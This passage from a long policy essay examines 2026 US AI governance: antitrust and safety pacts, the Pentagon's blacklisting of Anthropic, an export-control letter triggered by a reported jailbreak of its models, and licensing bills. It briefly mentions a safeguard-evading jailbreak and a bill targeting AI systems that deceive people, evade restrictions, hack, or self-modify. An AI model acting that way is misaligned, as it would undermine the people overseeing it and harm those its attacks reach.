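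The waiver looks less troubling if one separates discussing safety from agreeing on development speed. In a 2026 comment to the antitrust agencies, the Mercatus Center, a market-oriented research centre at George Mason University, suggested asking whether a collaboration is likely to harm consumers by restricting output, coordinating prices, excluding rivals or suppressing innovation. Companies that warn one another about a dangerous flaw, or share a method for isolating tests, do none of these things. A joint limit on development speed restricts output on purpose, so its defenders must argue that preventing harm to third parties justifies the harm to customers, an argument antitrust law rarely considers.

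The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026), a forum published in November, considered whether AI companies need special protection to slow development together. One position it put to contributors was that no exemption is needed, because existing legal principles can already recognise genuine, narrowly tailored cooperation. In March, Felstead had suggested a middle course in Lawfare, writing that antitrust agencies could promise to weigh good-faith safety research case by case. Such guidance would take nothing from customers and give the companies no new privilege. But private plaintiffs could still sue, and the guidance would probably not protect a binding agreement on speed.

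At the end of September, six AI companies signed an accord with Trump at the White House. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, reported that it covers internal controls, audits and board oversight, all voluntary. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Because such an accord sets no common limit on speed, it avoids much of the danger of a cartel but does not solve the prisoner's dilemma.

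By November, Amodei was asking for legislation. He still rejected a complete halt, but proposed compulsory risk assessments, testing and audits, outside evaluators, and speed limits to stop AI from fully taking over its own improvement. A law would remove most of the antitrust problem because, as Felstead points out, companies that obey a legal order are not conspiring. It would also bind companies that refused to join a pact, and the legislators who passed it would have to answer to voters. But it would give officials the power to decide how fast an entire industry may develop AI.

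## What happens when officials gain power over AI models?

If Congress limited the speed of AI development, officials would have to interpret and enforce the limit. Classical liberals have two theories about how officials use such power. Public choice economists ask what officials stand to gain from a decision. Hayek asked whether officials follow rules that everyone knows or decide each case as they see fit. Events in 2026 provide a test of both theories, because the US government blacklisted one AI developer and later caused it to withdraw its best models.

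### Who benefits from a regulator

Public choice economists assume that people have much the same motives in government as in business. Officials want larger budgets, politicians want votes, and lobbyists want favours for their clients. Ball explains in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) that the aim of this approach is to predict what a regulation will probably do, whatever it was meant to do.

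The economist George Stigler gave the best-known account of regulatory capture in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971). He concluded that industries usually seek out regulation and shape it for their own benefit, because the state can impose what competition would prevent, such as fixed prices or limits on new competitors. He pointed to the Civil Aeronautics Board, which regulated American airlines and had not allowed a new major carrier to start since 1938.

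Capture happens because a few people gain a lot while many people each lose a little. Suppose a rule costs 100 million customers $5 a year each and raises the profits of ten established companies by $40 million each. The customers lose $500 million and the companies gain $400 million, so the country is worse off. But no customer will spend an afternoon fighting over $5, while each company would spend a few million dollars on lobbyists.

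Regulatory capture can happen without corruption. Ball notes that it often grows out of ordinary contact between regulators and companies, especially in technical fields, where regulators know less than the companies and tend to defer to them.

Ball worries more about other interest groups than about the AI companies, since technology companies have rarely lobbied for barriers against competition in recent decades. AI threatens the income of teachers, doctors, lawyers, banks and media companies, which are among the most powerful lobbies in American politics. If a single agency controlled frontier AI, they could all press it to slow development, or to require a licensed professional to review any AI output that competes with the profession's own work. Ball calls this a "legal chokepoint". He thinks elected legislators should settle such conflicts in the open, because the questions are political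 even though they look technical.

Ball's argument is strongest against an agency with broad powers over AI. A lawyers' association would gain little by lobbying an agency that could only check whether developers isolate dangerous tests. Ball also accepts that lobbying will affect AI policy whatever form regulation takes, so moving a decision to Congress reduces the problem but doesn't remove it.

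### Rules and discretion

In *The Road to Serfdom*, Hayek wrote that under the rule of law, officials act by rules fixed and announced beforehand, so people can foresee how the state will use force and plan around it. He compared such rules to a highway code, and the alternative to telling each driver where to go. In *The Constitution of Liberty*, he added that rules should apply equally to everyone, including those who make them. He also wanted independent courts to examine the substance of an official's decision, not just whether the official had the power to make it.

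Hayek did not think these conditions ruled out safety regulation. *The Road to Serfdom* accepts bans on certain poisons, compulsory precautions in using them, limits on working hours and sanitary requirements, if the benefits exceed the costs. In *The Constitution of Liberty* he accepted factory and building regulations on similar terms. He warned that such rules raise costs and can discourage experiment, but he saw these as reasons to oppose particular rules rather than all safety rules. He even allowed the state to restrict who may sell poisons or firearms, as long as anyone who meets the stated qualifications may enter the trade and can enforce that right in court.

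Hayek also required general rules only for the state's use of coercion. A government needs discretion to run its own offices and buy its own supplies, as any large organisation does. So he would not object if a department stopped buying a company's software, but ordering other businesses to stop buying it would be coercion.

### The Department of War and Anthropic

The Department of War, as the Trump administration calls the Department of Defense, had been a satisfied customer of Anthropic. The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California records that American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude, the company's AI model, in 2024. In July 2025 the department awarded Anthropic an agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms for military users already permitted foreign intelligence analysis and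 offensive hacking, but they prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal weapons that act without human control.

In autumn 2025 the department told Anthropic to drop its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept those two. Dario Amodei argued that Claude was not reliable enough to run lethal weapons, and that existing law had not anticipated the surveillance that AI makes possible.

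Ball explains the surveillance problem in Mounk's podcast interview *Dean Ball on Who Should Control AI*. American officials generally need a warrant to tap a citizen's phone, but they may buy and analyse data that companies have collected. Until recently they had little reason to follow an ordinary person this way, because a skilled analyst's time cost too much. With millions of AI agents to do the work, the cost falls almost to zero. Anthropic's contract therefore limited surveillance that was legal but had mostly been too expensive to carry out.

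On February 24, 2026, the secretary of war, Pete Hegseth, told Anthropic's executives that no supplier would hold a veto over the department. He gave them until 5 p.m. on February 27 to agree. If they refused, he would designate the company a "supply chain risk", a label meant for suppliers who might sabotage or spy on government systems, or he might use the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply what national defence needs. The two threats are hard to reconcile, since one implies that Claude is a danger to the military and the other that the military can't do without it.

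Amodei refused on February 26. The next afternoon, before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth announced that no defence contractor could do any business with the company, even on work unrelated to the military. On Hayek's distinction, the government stopped behaving like a dissatisfied customer at this point. Amodei had repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier.

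Anthropic sued in two courts because the department relied on two statutes. In California, Judge Rita Lin temporarily blocked the government's measures in March and ruled for the company on most of its claims on August 27. She found that officials had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for criticising them, and the Fifth by denying it a chance to respond first. The government's only justification was a four-page memorandum that officials wrote after two of the three actions it was supposed to justify. Officials also conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings nobody can fully inspect. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reports that the department kept seeking work with the company after the designation.

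The appeals court in Washington, D.C., reached the opposite result under the other statute. In April it refused to suspend the designation during the case, although Anthropic said it could lose hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars in contracts. The judges weighed what they called a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interference with military supply during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. On September 25 the court ruled for the department.

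The judges disagreed about whether a supplier's motive matters. Congress had defined a supply chain risk partly as the danger that someone will "manipulate" a system to "deny" its use. The majority read these words as neutral, so that a company can be a risk if it openly refuses to allow some uses, whatever its reasons. Judge Karen Henderson, dissenting, thought Congress meant hostile people who act by deception. In her view, the majority's reading makes any contractor a risk if it is willing and able to enforce contract terms that the department considers unreasonable. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), written for a technology trade association that had supported Anthropic in court, warns that the ruling makes ordinary licence terms dangerous for suppliers.

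The government was reasonably concerned that soldiers cannot plan an operation around software whose maker might object to the operation, and that voters cannot remove a chief executive as they can a president. A classical liberal who considers defence a proper task of the state should accept both points. These points justify choosing a different supplier, but not banning Anthropic's dealings with third parties. In October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, which was still open in November.

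### The voluntary review

While the lawsuits continued, the White House was deciding how to handle models with strong hacking abilities. Some officials had talked publicly about an "FDA for AI", according to Tech Policy Press, but President Trump's June 2 order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, was milder. It gave officials 60 days to design a voluntary scheme in which a developer could give the government up to 30 days' access to a powerful model before releasing it to other "trusted partners", which the government would help choose.

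An earlier draft allowed the government up to 90 days, and some people in the industry pushed for 14, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR. A public choice economist would expect the companies to win some of what they asked for. But the shorter period isn't proof of capture, because a long delay also keeps a useful tool from the people who defend computer networks.

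The order is less satisfactory by Hayek's standards. The director of the National Security Agency, which runs American electronic spying, uses a classified test to decide which models count as powerful enough. The law firm Ropes & Gray points out that developers may not know in advance whether a model qualifies, and that the public cannot comment on the criteria. The firm also expects that a voluntary scheme will become compulsory in practice if most companies join, and that the choice of trusted partners will give some businesses an early advantage.

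Section 3 of the order states that nothing in that section authorises a compulsory licence for releasing AI models. This prevents officials from using the section to demand a licence, but it doesn't stop them from demanding one under other laws. The order leaves agencies' existing powers under those laws unchanged and creates no right that anyone can enforce against the government in court.

### The letter of June 12

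Anthropic released two versions of a new model on June 9. Mythos 5 went to a small group of partners who use it to protect computer systems. Fable 5, with much stronger safeguards against misuse, went to the public.

At 5:21 p.m. on Friday, June 12, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department, which administers export controls. The company now needed a licence before any foreign national, including its own employees in the United States, could use either model. The letter did not explain the specific security concern, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The company had no reliable way to check users' nationality at short notice, so it shut off both models for everyone.

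The government acted after researchers at Amazon found a "jailbreak", a way of phrasing requests that gets around a model's safeguards. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that David Sacks, formerly the White House's chief adviser on AI, said the flaw made a cyberweapon usable and that Anthropic had refused to fix it or withdraw the model. An unnamed senior official blamed the company's "recklessness" and said its response had destroyed trust, according to Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*. People close to Anthropic denied to Fox Business that the company had refused to fix anything, and said officials gave no details in their first call and wanted the model withdrawn within 90 minutes.

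Anthropic also disputed the danger, reporting in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that weaker models already on sale, including a competitor's, could find the same software flaws. In one case Fable had also produced code showing how to exploit a flaw, but every other model the company tested could do the same. If this is right, the order removed only abilities that attackers could get elsewhere. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that conclusion, and the government never published its own evidence.

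On June 26 the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again. On June 30, after 18 days, he withdrew the controls entirely, citing his department's assessment of the risks the models "now" presented, as quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. He wrote that the government had worked to ensure Fable's "alignment" with American interests, Fortune (2026) reported.

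By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time but also rejected more harmless programming requests. The company had offered the government earlier access to future models, staff to work alongside official testers, and a share of its computing power. No statute required any of this. Each promise may be sensible, and some extended work the company was already doing. But Anthropic was negotiating while its main product was off the market, so the promises were not voluntary in the ordinary sense.

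Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, defended the letter before a House committee in July. He testified that other departments had not reviewed it (S&P Global, 2026). When a company applies for an export licence, the departments of State, Defense and Energy examine the application, but they need not approve a letter telling a company that it must apply. Officials could therefore stop a product with less review than they needed to allow it. Kessler said the decision followed the government's own assessment of the risk. When asked how officials could get the next company to cooperate, he said companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models".

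That answer shows how the voluntary scheme and the letter work together. A developer can decline the 30-day review, but it knows that a similar letter might follow. On the same day that Lutnick partly relaxed the controls on Anthropic, another developer released its new models first to a small group whose names it had given the government. It called this a short-term step at the government's request.

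### Is answering a prompt an export?

American export law covers technology as well as physical goods. If a company in Texas shows controlled blueprints to a Brazilian engineer in its own office, the law treats that as an export to Brazil, called a "deemed export". A deemed export occurs only if the technology is "released", so the legality of the letter depends partly on whether a model's answer counts as a release of the model.

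Past practice suggests that export controls don't cover remote use of an AI model. A person who uses Fable sends a request and gets a reply without ever seeing the model's weights, the billions of numbers that make it work. The Commerce Department advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely is not an export, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). In 2016 the department added that having potential access to a technology does not count as a release of it. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which would have been unnecessary if the department already had the power to control it.

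The government's best counterargument is distillation, in which someone sends a model a huge number of questions and trains another model on the answers. This can transfer some of the original's abilities without copying its weights, and Anthropic itself had accused Chinese companies of doing it. But Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* compares distillation to reverse-engineering object code, the form of a program that a computer runs. With effort, an engineer can work back from object code to the code the programmers wrote, yet the regulations don't treat showing object code to a foreigner as a deemed export.

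Rozenshtein also suggests that a single answer might count as controlled technology if it contained the information needed to build, for example, a tool for cyberattacks. Controlling such answers would fit the danger better, but the department required a licence for the models as a whole and named no such items. It also relied on a rule about military intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia, then applied the restriction to every foreign national. One customer with employees in Canada sued on June 23.

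Rozenshtein considers the legal authority plausible, unlike the earlier attempt to brand Anthropic a supply chain risk. Even if he is right, a lawyer who had studied the rules on June 11 would probably have told the company that it could serve foreign customers without a licence. Hayek wanted rules announced in advance so that this kind of advice would be reliable. If remote access counts as an export, officials could send the same kind of letter to almost any American company that sells AI over the internet.

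### How well the theories fit

Measured against Hayek's conditions, the three measures come out differently.

| Condition | Supply chain designation | June 2 order | June 12 letter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies knew the standard beforehand | Only as wording that judges read in opposite ways | No, the test is classified | No |
| It applied to everyone in the same position | No, one company | Yes, to any developer that volunteers | No, one company |
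| A court could review it | Yes, with conflicting results | Barely, since it creates no enforceable rights | A customer sued within 11 days, but a private deal ended the controls |

The letter's breadth and its focus on one company, as well as its greater secrecy, made it worse than an ordinary safety rule. Officials had used such letters for years, mostly to stop sales of computer chips to particular Chinese buyers, and Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* calls the breadth of this one unprecedented. The article also finds no clear reason why only Anthropic's models needed controls. Rozenshtein noted reports that the government had no plans to restrict other models with comparable hacking abilities.

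The evidence for capture is weaker. Amazon sells its own AI services, which gave it a possible motive to use the government to remove a competitor's product. But Amazon is also a major investor in Anthropic and supplies much of its computing power, so it stood to lose from the shutdown. Researchers who find a flaw in a widely used product also have good reason to report it.

In 2025 Ball had feared that professions threatened by AI would lean on a central AI regulator, but that played no visible part either. There was no such regulator. Officials used powers that Congress had given them to use against foreign spies and smugglers, and the pressure came from people responsible for security. Ball had described the export-control bureau as underfunded and equipped with outdated computers. By July 2026 it was asking Congress to raise its enforcement budget from $122 million to $301 million. Public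 choice economists would expect such a request from any agency that had just found a new use for its powers, but an underfunded bureau with more work would ask for the same thing.

So declining to create an AI agency doesn't by itself keep officials away from frontier AI. We can learn less from these events about how officials would treat other companies, because Anthropic had already quarrelled publicly with the administration, and Hegseth celebrated the June letter as proof that he had been right to expel the company. Nobody can separate the effects of officials' discretion from the effects of that quarrel. A different administration might have used the same powers more fairly, but Hayek wanted rules so that liberty would not depend on who holds office.

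The events also don't settle whether officials were wrong about the danger. If the jailbreak would have helped a serious attacker, the shutdown prevented harm that nobody will ever see. Anthropic thinks government should be able to block unsafe releases through a process set out in law and based on technical facts. The case against the June letter is mainly about how officials used their power, and it would apply even if they were right about the danger.

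### Limit the government, or give it a narrow job?

Cato and Ball both supported Anthropic in the Washington appeals court, though in separate briefs. They drew different lessons from the affair.

Cato's priority is to restrain officials. Londoño argues that unclear powers to punish AI companies endanger constitutionally protected expression, so guardrails on government are as urgent as guardrails on the companies. These limits on government could draw on the court rulings. They could require officials to give written reasons and hear the company before imposing a penalty, which Judge Lin found officials had failed to do. They could also require officials to treat models with the same abilities alike, and make emergency restrictions lapse unless a court approves them.

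These limits would have helped in 2026, but they don't address the danger that prompted officials to act. If a model really could disable a hospital network, a government with no lawful way to respond would look for one, and judges tend to defer when officials invoke national security.

In *Before Leviathan Wakes*, published by Hyperdimensional after the Department of War dispute but before the events of June, Ball argues that national defence is one of the main reasons for having a state, so a technology that could cause catastrophe will involve the state whatever libertarians want. He fears a government takeover that would reserve frontier AI for security officials and a few favoured partners. He calls this the "ultimate dystopia", because it would give the government an unprecedented instrument of tyranny and deprive everyone else of the technology's benefits. He made a similar point to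 Mounk by asking him to imagine that the government owned every bank and could see and control all spending.

Ball thinks libertarians who deny the catastrophic risks of AI gain only a little time, and should instead define a narrow role for the state while they still can. He quotes Cowen, who wants "sustainable methods of perpetual interference" that do some good for safety and make governments feel in control without giving them too much actual control. Ball himself proposes placing private institutions between the government and the developers.

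Ball's prediction that the state would step in came true in June 2026. The administration had boasted of cutting the rules on AI developers, and ten days after repeating the boast it took a leading model off the market. But the June 2 order was an attempt to give officials a modest, defined role, and it didn't restrain them. Ball could fairly answer that the order didn't define their role, because it preserved every power they already had. A statute could restrain them more, because Congress can take powers away.

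A more pessimistic libertarian would reply that a statute won't hold back a determined state either. The economist Anthony de Jasay, in *Against Politics* (1997), compared constitutional limits to a chastity belt whose wearer has the key, because the government interprets and enforces its own limits. The historian Robert Higgs argued in *Crisis and Leviathan* (1987) that governments grow during emergencies and never shrink all the way back. A libertarian who agrees could cite the Washington appeals court, which let officials use an anti-sabotage law against a company that had openly refused a contract term. On this view, Ball's narrow role would give the security services a budget, a staff and a respectable title, and they would expand that role at the next emergency.

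The pessimists underrate how much the law did. Judge Lin struck down the broadest measures against Anthropic, and Democrats on a House committee publicly challenged the June letter. If no law can restrain officials, as the pessimists argue, then refusing to pass an AI law won't restrain them either, and they will keep the powers they already have. But the pessimists are right that a new law can simply add to those powers, and Ball's strategy depends on avoiding that.

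DW's *US floats AI 'kill switch' to stop rogue AI models* (2026) describes the AI Kill Switch Act, which the Democrat Ted Lieu and the Republican Nathaniel Moran introduced in Congress in July, after the attack on Hugging Face. A law with published grounds for a shutdown and a quick appeal to a judge would meet most of Hayek's conditions. But it would protect developers only if officials had no other way to order a shutdown. If the Commerce Department could still do so by private letter, officials could choose whichever route had fewer rules.

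## Should developers need permission to train or release a model?

A kill switch lets officials stop a model that already exists, whereas a licensing system requires developers to get officials' approval before training or releasing one. Licensing reverses the presumption of liberty, because the developer has to justify itself to the government. Most classical liberals accept this reversal for airline pilots and for people who want to own plutonium, but they disagree about whether frontier AI is similar enough to those cases.

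### Three stages

The modern proposal for licensing dates from July 2023, when Markus Anderljung, Joslyn Barnhart and colleagues, some of them employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, published *Frontier AI Regulation*. They thought ordinary product law might fail for the most capable models because dangerous abilities can appear unexpectedly, safeguards on a released model are hard to get right, and a copied model spreads quickly. They wanted government to start with safety standards and compulsory registration. They considered licensing, their strongest measure, justified only where evidence pointed to large-scale harm and milder rules looked inadequate. They warned that licensing the models of 2023 could burden developers out of proportion to the danger.

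Officials could demand a licence at any of three stages.

| Stage | Evidence officials could examine | Harm a refusal could prevent | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | Security against theft, planned computing power, plans for testing along the way | Theft of a dangerous model, accidents during training | Nobody can test a model that doesn't exist yet |
| Internal use | Early test results, isolation of the company's network, the tasks staff will give the model | An attack that starts inside the company | Staff use unfinished models daily, so officials would be supervising ordinary work |
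| Release | Full test results, safeguards against misuse | Misuse by customers, publication of a model that nobody can recall | It comes too late for anything that goes wrong in the laboratory |

Anderljung and his coauthors argued that a release licence might not be enough, because thieves can steal an unreleased model and a company may use one internally without selling it. The 2026 attack on Hugging Face supports their argument, since no release licence would have stopped it. They compared a training licence to the special certificate that the builder of an experimental aircraft needs before a test flight. They also cited the requirement that American laboratories holding dangerous germs register with the government and accept inspections.

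The same paper warns that its proposed power to hold back frontier models could serve narrow political interests or an authoritarian government. It therefore asks what minimum powers a regulator needs and what checks should apply to them. It also raises concerns about regulatory capture and the cost to new companies. Howard's 2023 essay on concentrated power was largely a reply to this paper. The Commerce Department's letter of June 2026, which imposed a licence on one company's models without warning, is close to what the paper warned about.

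### The comparison with medicines

Supporters of a release licence often call it "an FDA for AI", and libertarians have attacked it under that name, as in Reason's *We Absolutely Do Not Need an FDA for AI*. *An FDA for AI?* (2024), by the Harvard political scientist Daniel Carpenter, who wrote a history of the FDA, and Carson Ezell, is a careful study of the comparison. It describes approval regulation as a system in which a company must run a minimum set of experiments and the government decides whether to grant permission based at least partly on the results.

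Requiring approval before release, as with drugs, suits AI in some ways. Without that requirement, a company has little reason to pay for experiments that might reveal a fault in its own product. Customers can't judge a model by looking at it any more than patients can judge a pill, so a trustworthy test helps honest sellers as well as buyers.

Carpenter and Ezell found several problems with comparing AI to drugs. A drug is one chemical that stays the same after approval, whereas a developer keeps updating a model and customers connect it to new tools, so it is hard to define the product that officials approved. Doctors know roughly what kinds of harm a drug can do, but much of the danger from AI is uncertain in Frank Knight's sense, meaning that its probability can't be estimated. A bad drug mostly hurts the people who take it, while harm from AI can spread to people who never used it. Several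 companies may also share the work of building, adapting and selling one AI product, which makes it unclear who should apply for approval. Carpenter and Ezell concluded that governments should first learn from lighter regulation and that better testing methods might remove some of these obstacles.

Even a good test can block more safe models than dangerous ones if few models are dangerous. Suppose officials review 100 models, of which two are dangerous, and their test catches 90% of dangerous models but also fails 10% of safe ones. On average they block 1.8 dangerous models and 9.8 safe ones, so about five in every six refusals are mistakes. Licensing is still worthwhile if releasing a dangerous model does more than about five and a half times as much harm as blocking a safe one. That is unlikely for a chatbot that gives poor tax advice, but very likely for a model that could help somebody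 start an epidemic.

The economist Milton Friedman thought officials would not fairly weigh the mistake of approving a harmful drug against the mistake of delaying a good one. When they approve a harmful drug, newspapers report on the victims and Congress holds hearings, but patients who die because a good drug was delayed rarely know that it could have saved them. The economist Sam Peltzman found in 1973 that the number of new drugs reaching Americans each year had fallen by more than half after Congress tightened the approval rules in 1962. Critics replied that innovation had slowed in other countries too. The 1962 law followed the thalidomide disaster, in which a sedative caused severe birth defects in thousands of babies, mostly in Europe. Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the FDA, had refused to approve the drug.

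### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

On September 23, 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont and Representative Greg Casar of Texas introduced the most restrictive proposal now before Congress, which combines a permanent ban, a temporary pause and a licensing system. In March, Sanders had introduced a cruder bill, the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), to stop construction of new data centres until Congress legislated on AI. British lawmakers also have a bill against superintelligence, as Perrigo (2026) reports in *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI*.

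According to Stan (2026), in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*, the ban would apply to a system that outperforms people in most domains or tasks, or that can plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. The sponsors had narrowed the wording since they announced the bill on September 3. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, the summary Sanders and Casar published then, also covered a system that matched people across a broad range of tasks, or that somebody could easily modify to do so.

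A separate clause covers systems much closer to the present. Del Schlangen, writing in the libertarian magazine Reason in November, quotes the text as introduced, which defines a "superintelligence precursor characteristic" as one that "could lead to" superintelligence and lists six of them. The clause would bar anyone from developing, possessing, funding or deploying a system with even one, including inside a company. The first is the capacity to automate or greatly accelerate AI research, and another is the capacity to get around restrictions and hack into computers. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reports that the list also includes helping to design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, deceiving people, and modifying the system's own functions.

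The pause would begin immediately and cover systems trained with 10²⁵ or more operations. That threshold is a tenth of the 10²⁶ that Anderljung and his coauthors suggested as an example in 2023, and about half of what outside researchers think OpenAI used to train GPT-4. A data centre with 10,000 chips, each doing 2 × 10¹⁵ operations a second and busy 40% of the time, would reach it in about two weeks.

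The pause would end when a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules. After that, any company that built or sold advanced AI would need a charter from the department. It would also have to submit a plan before developing a system and get final approval before offering it to the public.

People who broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years, a penalty Sanders and Casar compare to existing ones for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Companies would face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty", which MeriTalk, a government technology news site, explains as forced dissolution.

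Current employees of AI companies endorsed the bill. Swante Scholz, a Google DeepMind engineer speaking for himself, called an existential catastrophe the "most likely outcome" of the present path, as Cappelletti (2026) reports in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*. Some people inside the companies therefore share the fear, but a few endorsements don't show how common it is there. Cappelletti thought the bill was unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress. It will lapse when the new Congress meets in January 2027, so its sponsors would have to reintroduce it.

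### The Act and the four tests

Mill's harm principle easily justifies the part of the ban that covers systems able to destroy humanity. Few liberals would defend a right to own one, just as Warren would not defend Professor Evil's machine. The part that covers systems that outperform people is harder to justify, because a system could beat people at most office work without endangering anyone, and job losses would not count as harm in Mill's sense.

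To apply the precursor clause, officials would need to know what "could lead to" superintelligence. Nobody knows this, because researchers disagree about how superintelligence would arise. The clause also applies regardless of how people use a system. Mythos is excellent at hacking, one of the listed traits, and companies used it to repair their software. A register of customers, the measure Mill preferred for poisons, would have preserved that benefit.

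The Act's worst flaw is the power it would give a cabinet secretary to grant or refuse the charter on which an entire company depends. Sanders says he wants to stop "a handful of Big Tech CEOs" from writing their own rules, and Hayek's example of the owner of the last spring in an oasis gives a liberal some reason to sympathise. But the secretary would serve at the president's pleasure, and in 2026 would have answered to an administration that had just tried to cut Anthropic off from its customers. The pause also lasts until the department is fully staffed, so a president who disliked AI could extend it indefinitely by leaving a few posts empty. An expiry date on the pause would remove that danger with few drawbacks.

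Less coercive measures are available for most of what the Act covers. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, praised the sponsors for taking superintelligence seriously but told Roll Call that "a more measured approach is necessary". *It Wouldn't Be Intelligent to Ban AI Superintelligence* (2026), a column in the conservative outlet Townhall, favored regulation and better security over a ban. But once somebody has built a system that could end humanity, it is hard to name a milder measure that would work.

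### Punishment for what a system might do

In Reason, Schlangen mainly objects that the Act would ban systems for what they could do, not for harm they have done. He adds that it would apply to models already in use. When the sponsors introduced the bill, they said today's models can hack into computers and "automate research to build smarter AI". The Act lists both traits, so by the sponsors' own description, leading developers would be breaking the law as soon as it took effect, whatever precautions they took.

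The criminal penalties apply to reckless violations as well as intentional ones. In criminal law, recklessness means knowingly taking a serious risk. An engineer who starts a large training run knows that a forbidden trait may appear, so a prosecutor could call nearly any such run reckless. The penalties could also discourage testing, because finding a listed trait would give a company proof that it possessed an illegal system.

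Punishing dangerous conduct before anyone gets hurt can be consistent with liberalism. Mill would have punished a policeman for being drunk on duty, and drivers can lose their licences for speeding on an empty road. Both the policeman and the driver know exactly what they must not do. A law against running an autonomous hacking model on a network connected to the internet would be just as clear.

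In an interview released on November 11, Casar proposed a narrower "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement, which he said should be a priority in the new Congress and might attract Republicans. Earlier that month METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, had estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, mostly because AI was helping with the research. A bill limited to self-improvement would let hospitals and programmers keep using the models they have. But it would have to define how much help from AI counts as self-improvement, and the September bill mentions the term once without defining it.

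### A compulsory test without a pass mark

Government could instead require a test and leave the decision to the developer. Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, proposed this in the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025. The bill would give the Department of Energy 90 days to set up a programme to test the most powerful systems for dangerous behaviour, and would fine developers that did not comply at least $1 million a day, according to Legisletter's *S. 2938* (2025). A proposal from Senator Blackburn's office includes a similar programme.

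Under Hawley's bill, a developer may not deploy a system without taking part in testing. But the bill sets no pass mark, so a company that cooperated fully could release a model that did badly. A bank might then refuse to buy the model, and a court might later ask why the company ignored the warning. Officials would learn what the most capable systems can do without gaining a veto over their release.

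A classical liberal should find this much easier to accept than a licence, with two reservations. Officials could delay a release indefinitely by repeatedly asking for more material, which would amount to a veto, so the law should set a deadline. The bill also goes beyond testing. In the text on congress.wiki, the department must develop options for preventing or managing superintelligence, "including potential nationalization", and send Congress a plan for permanent oversight within 360 days. Ball and Cowen hope a limited role for government will prevent just such a state takeover of frontier AI.

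If nobody can block a model after it is tested, the test also can't protect anyone from a developer willing to take the risk. If a test showed that a model could help an amateur make a deadly virus, most people would want somebody to have the power to stop its release.

Some proposals are milder. The Stop Rogue AI Act, which Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced in September, would have a federal agency publish voluntary standards for AI agents, according to Common Dreams. A discussion draft of a Great American Artificial Intelligence Act would rely on a federal standards centre and independent verification organisations, according to a summary by Rep. Trahan's office.

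### Prior restraint

English printers once needed the government's permission to publish. Parliament let that system lapse in 1695, and the jurist William Blackstone later described the liberty of the press as freedom from restraint before publication, though not from punishment afterwards. American courts inherited his suspicion of "prior restraint". Requiring a licence to release a model looks like the old system to many libertarians, since models produce text and developers would need approval to publish them.

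American courts have considered similar restrictions. In the 1990s the government required a licence to publish encryption software abroad, treating it as a weapon. The mathematician Daniel Bernstein sued, and in 1999 an appeals panel held that the requirement was an unconstitutional prior restraint on his source code. The full court withdrew the opinion when it agreed to rehear the case, and the government relaxed its rules before any final ruling. Earlier, in 1979, a judge stopped a magazine called The Progressive from publishing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. The government gave up about six months later because another publication had printed similar information. So judges may accept a prior restraint when they fear a catastrophe, but the restraint fails if the information is already available elsewhere.

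The free-speech objection is strongest against requiring a licence to publish a model that anyone can download. That requirement most closely resembles the one in Bernstein's case, although programmers can read source code and nobody can read a model's weights. The objection is much weaker against requiring a licence for training. A company that runs thousands of chips in a warehouse has not published anything, and the danger to outsiders comes from what the system does, as it does with a chemical plant.

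The Supreme Court has also shown how to limit a licensing system. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), it considered a state board that had to approve films before cinemas could show them. The court required the board, not the cinema, to go to a judge and prove that a film was unprotected by the First Amendment. The board could hold back a film only for a short, fixed period, and a court had to make a final decision promptly. Congress could apply the same rules to AI releases even if judges decided that models are not speech.

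### Who can afford a licence

In May 2023 Sam Altman asked a Senate subcommittee to create an agency that would license AI models above a certain level of capability. Following Stigler, an economist would ask what OpenAI stood to gain. If a licence cost $50 million, it would take 0.2% of the yearly revenue of a company with $25 billion in sales, but half the revenue of a company with $100 million. The smaller company might also have nothing to sell while it waited for a decision.

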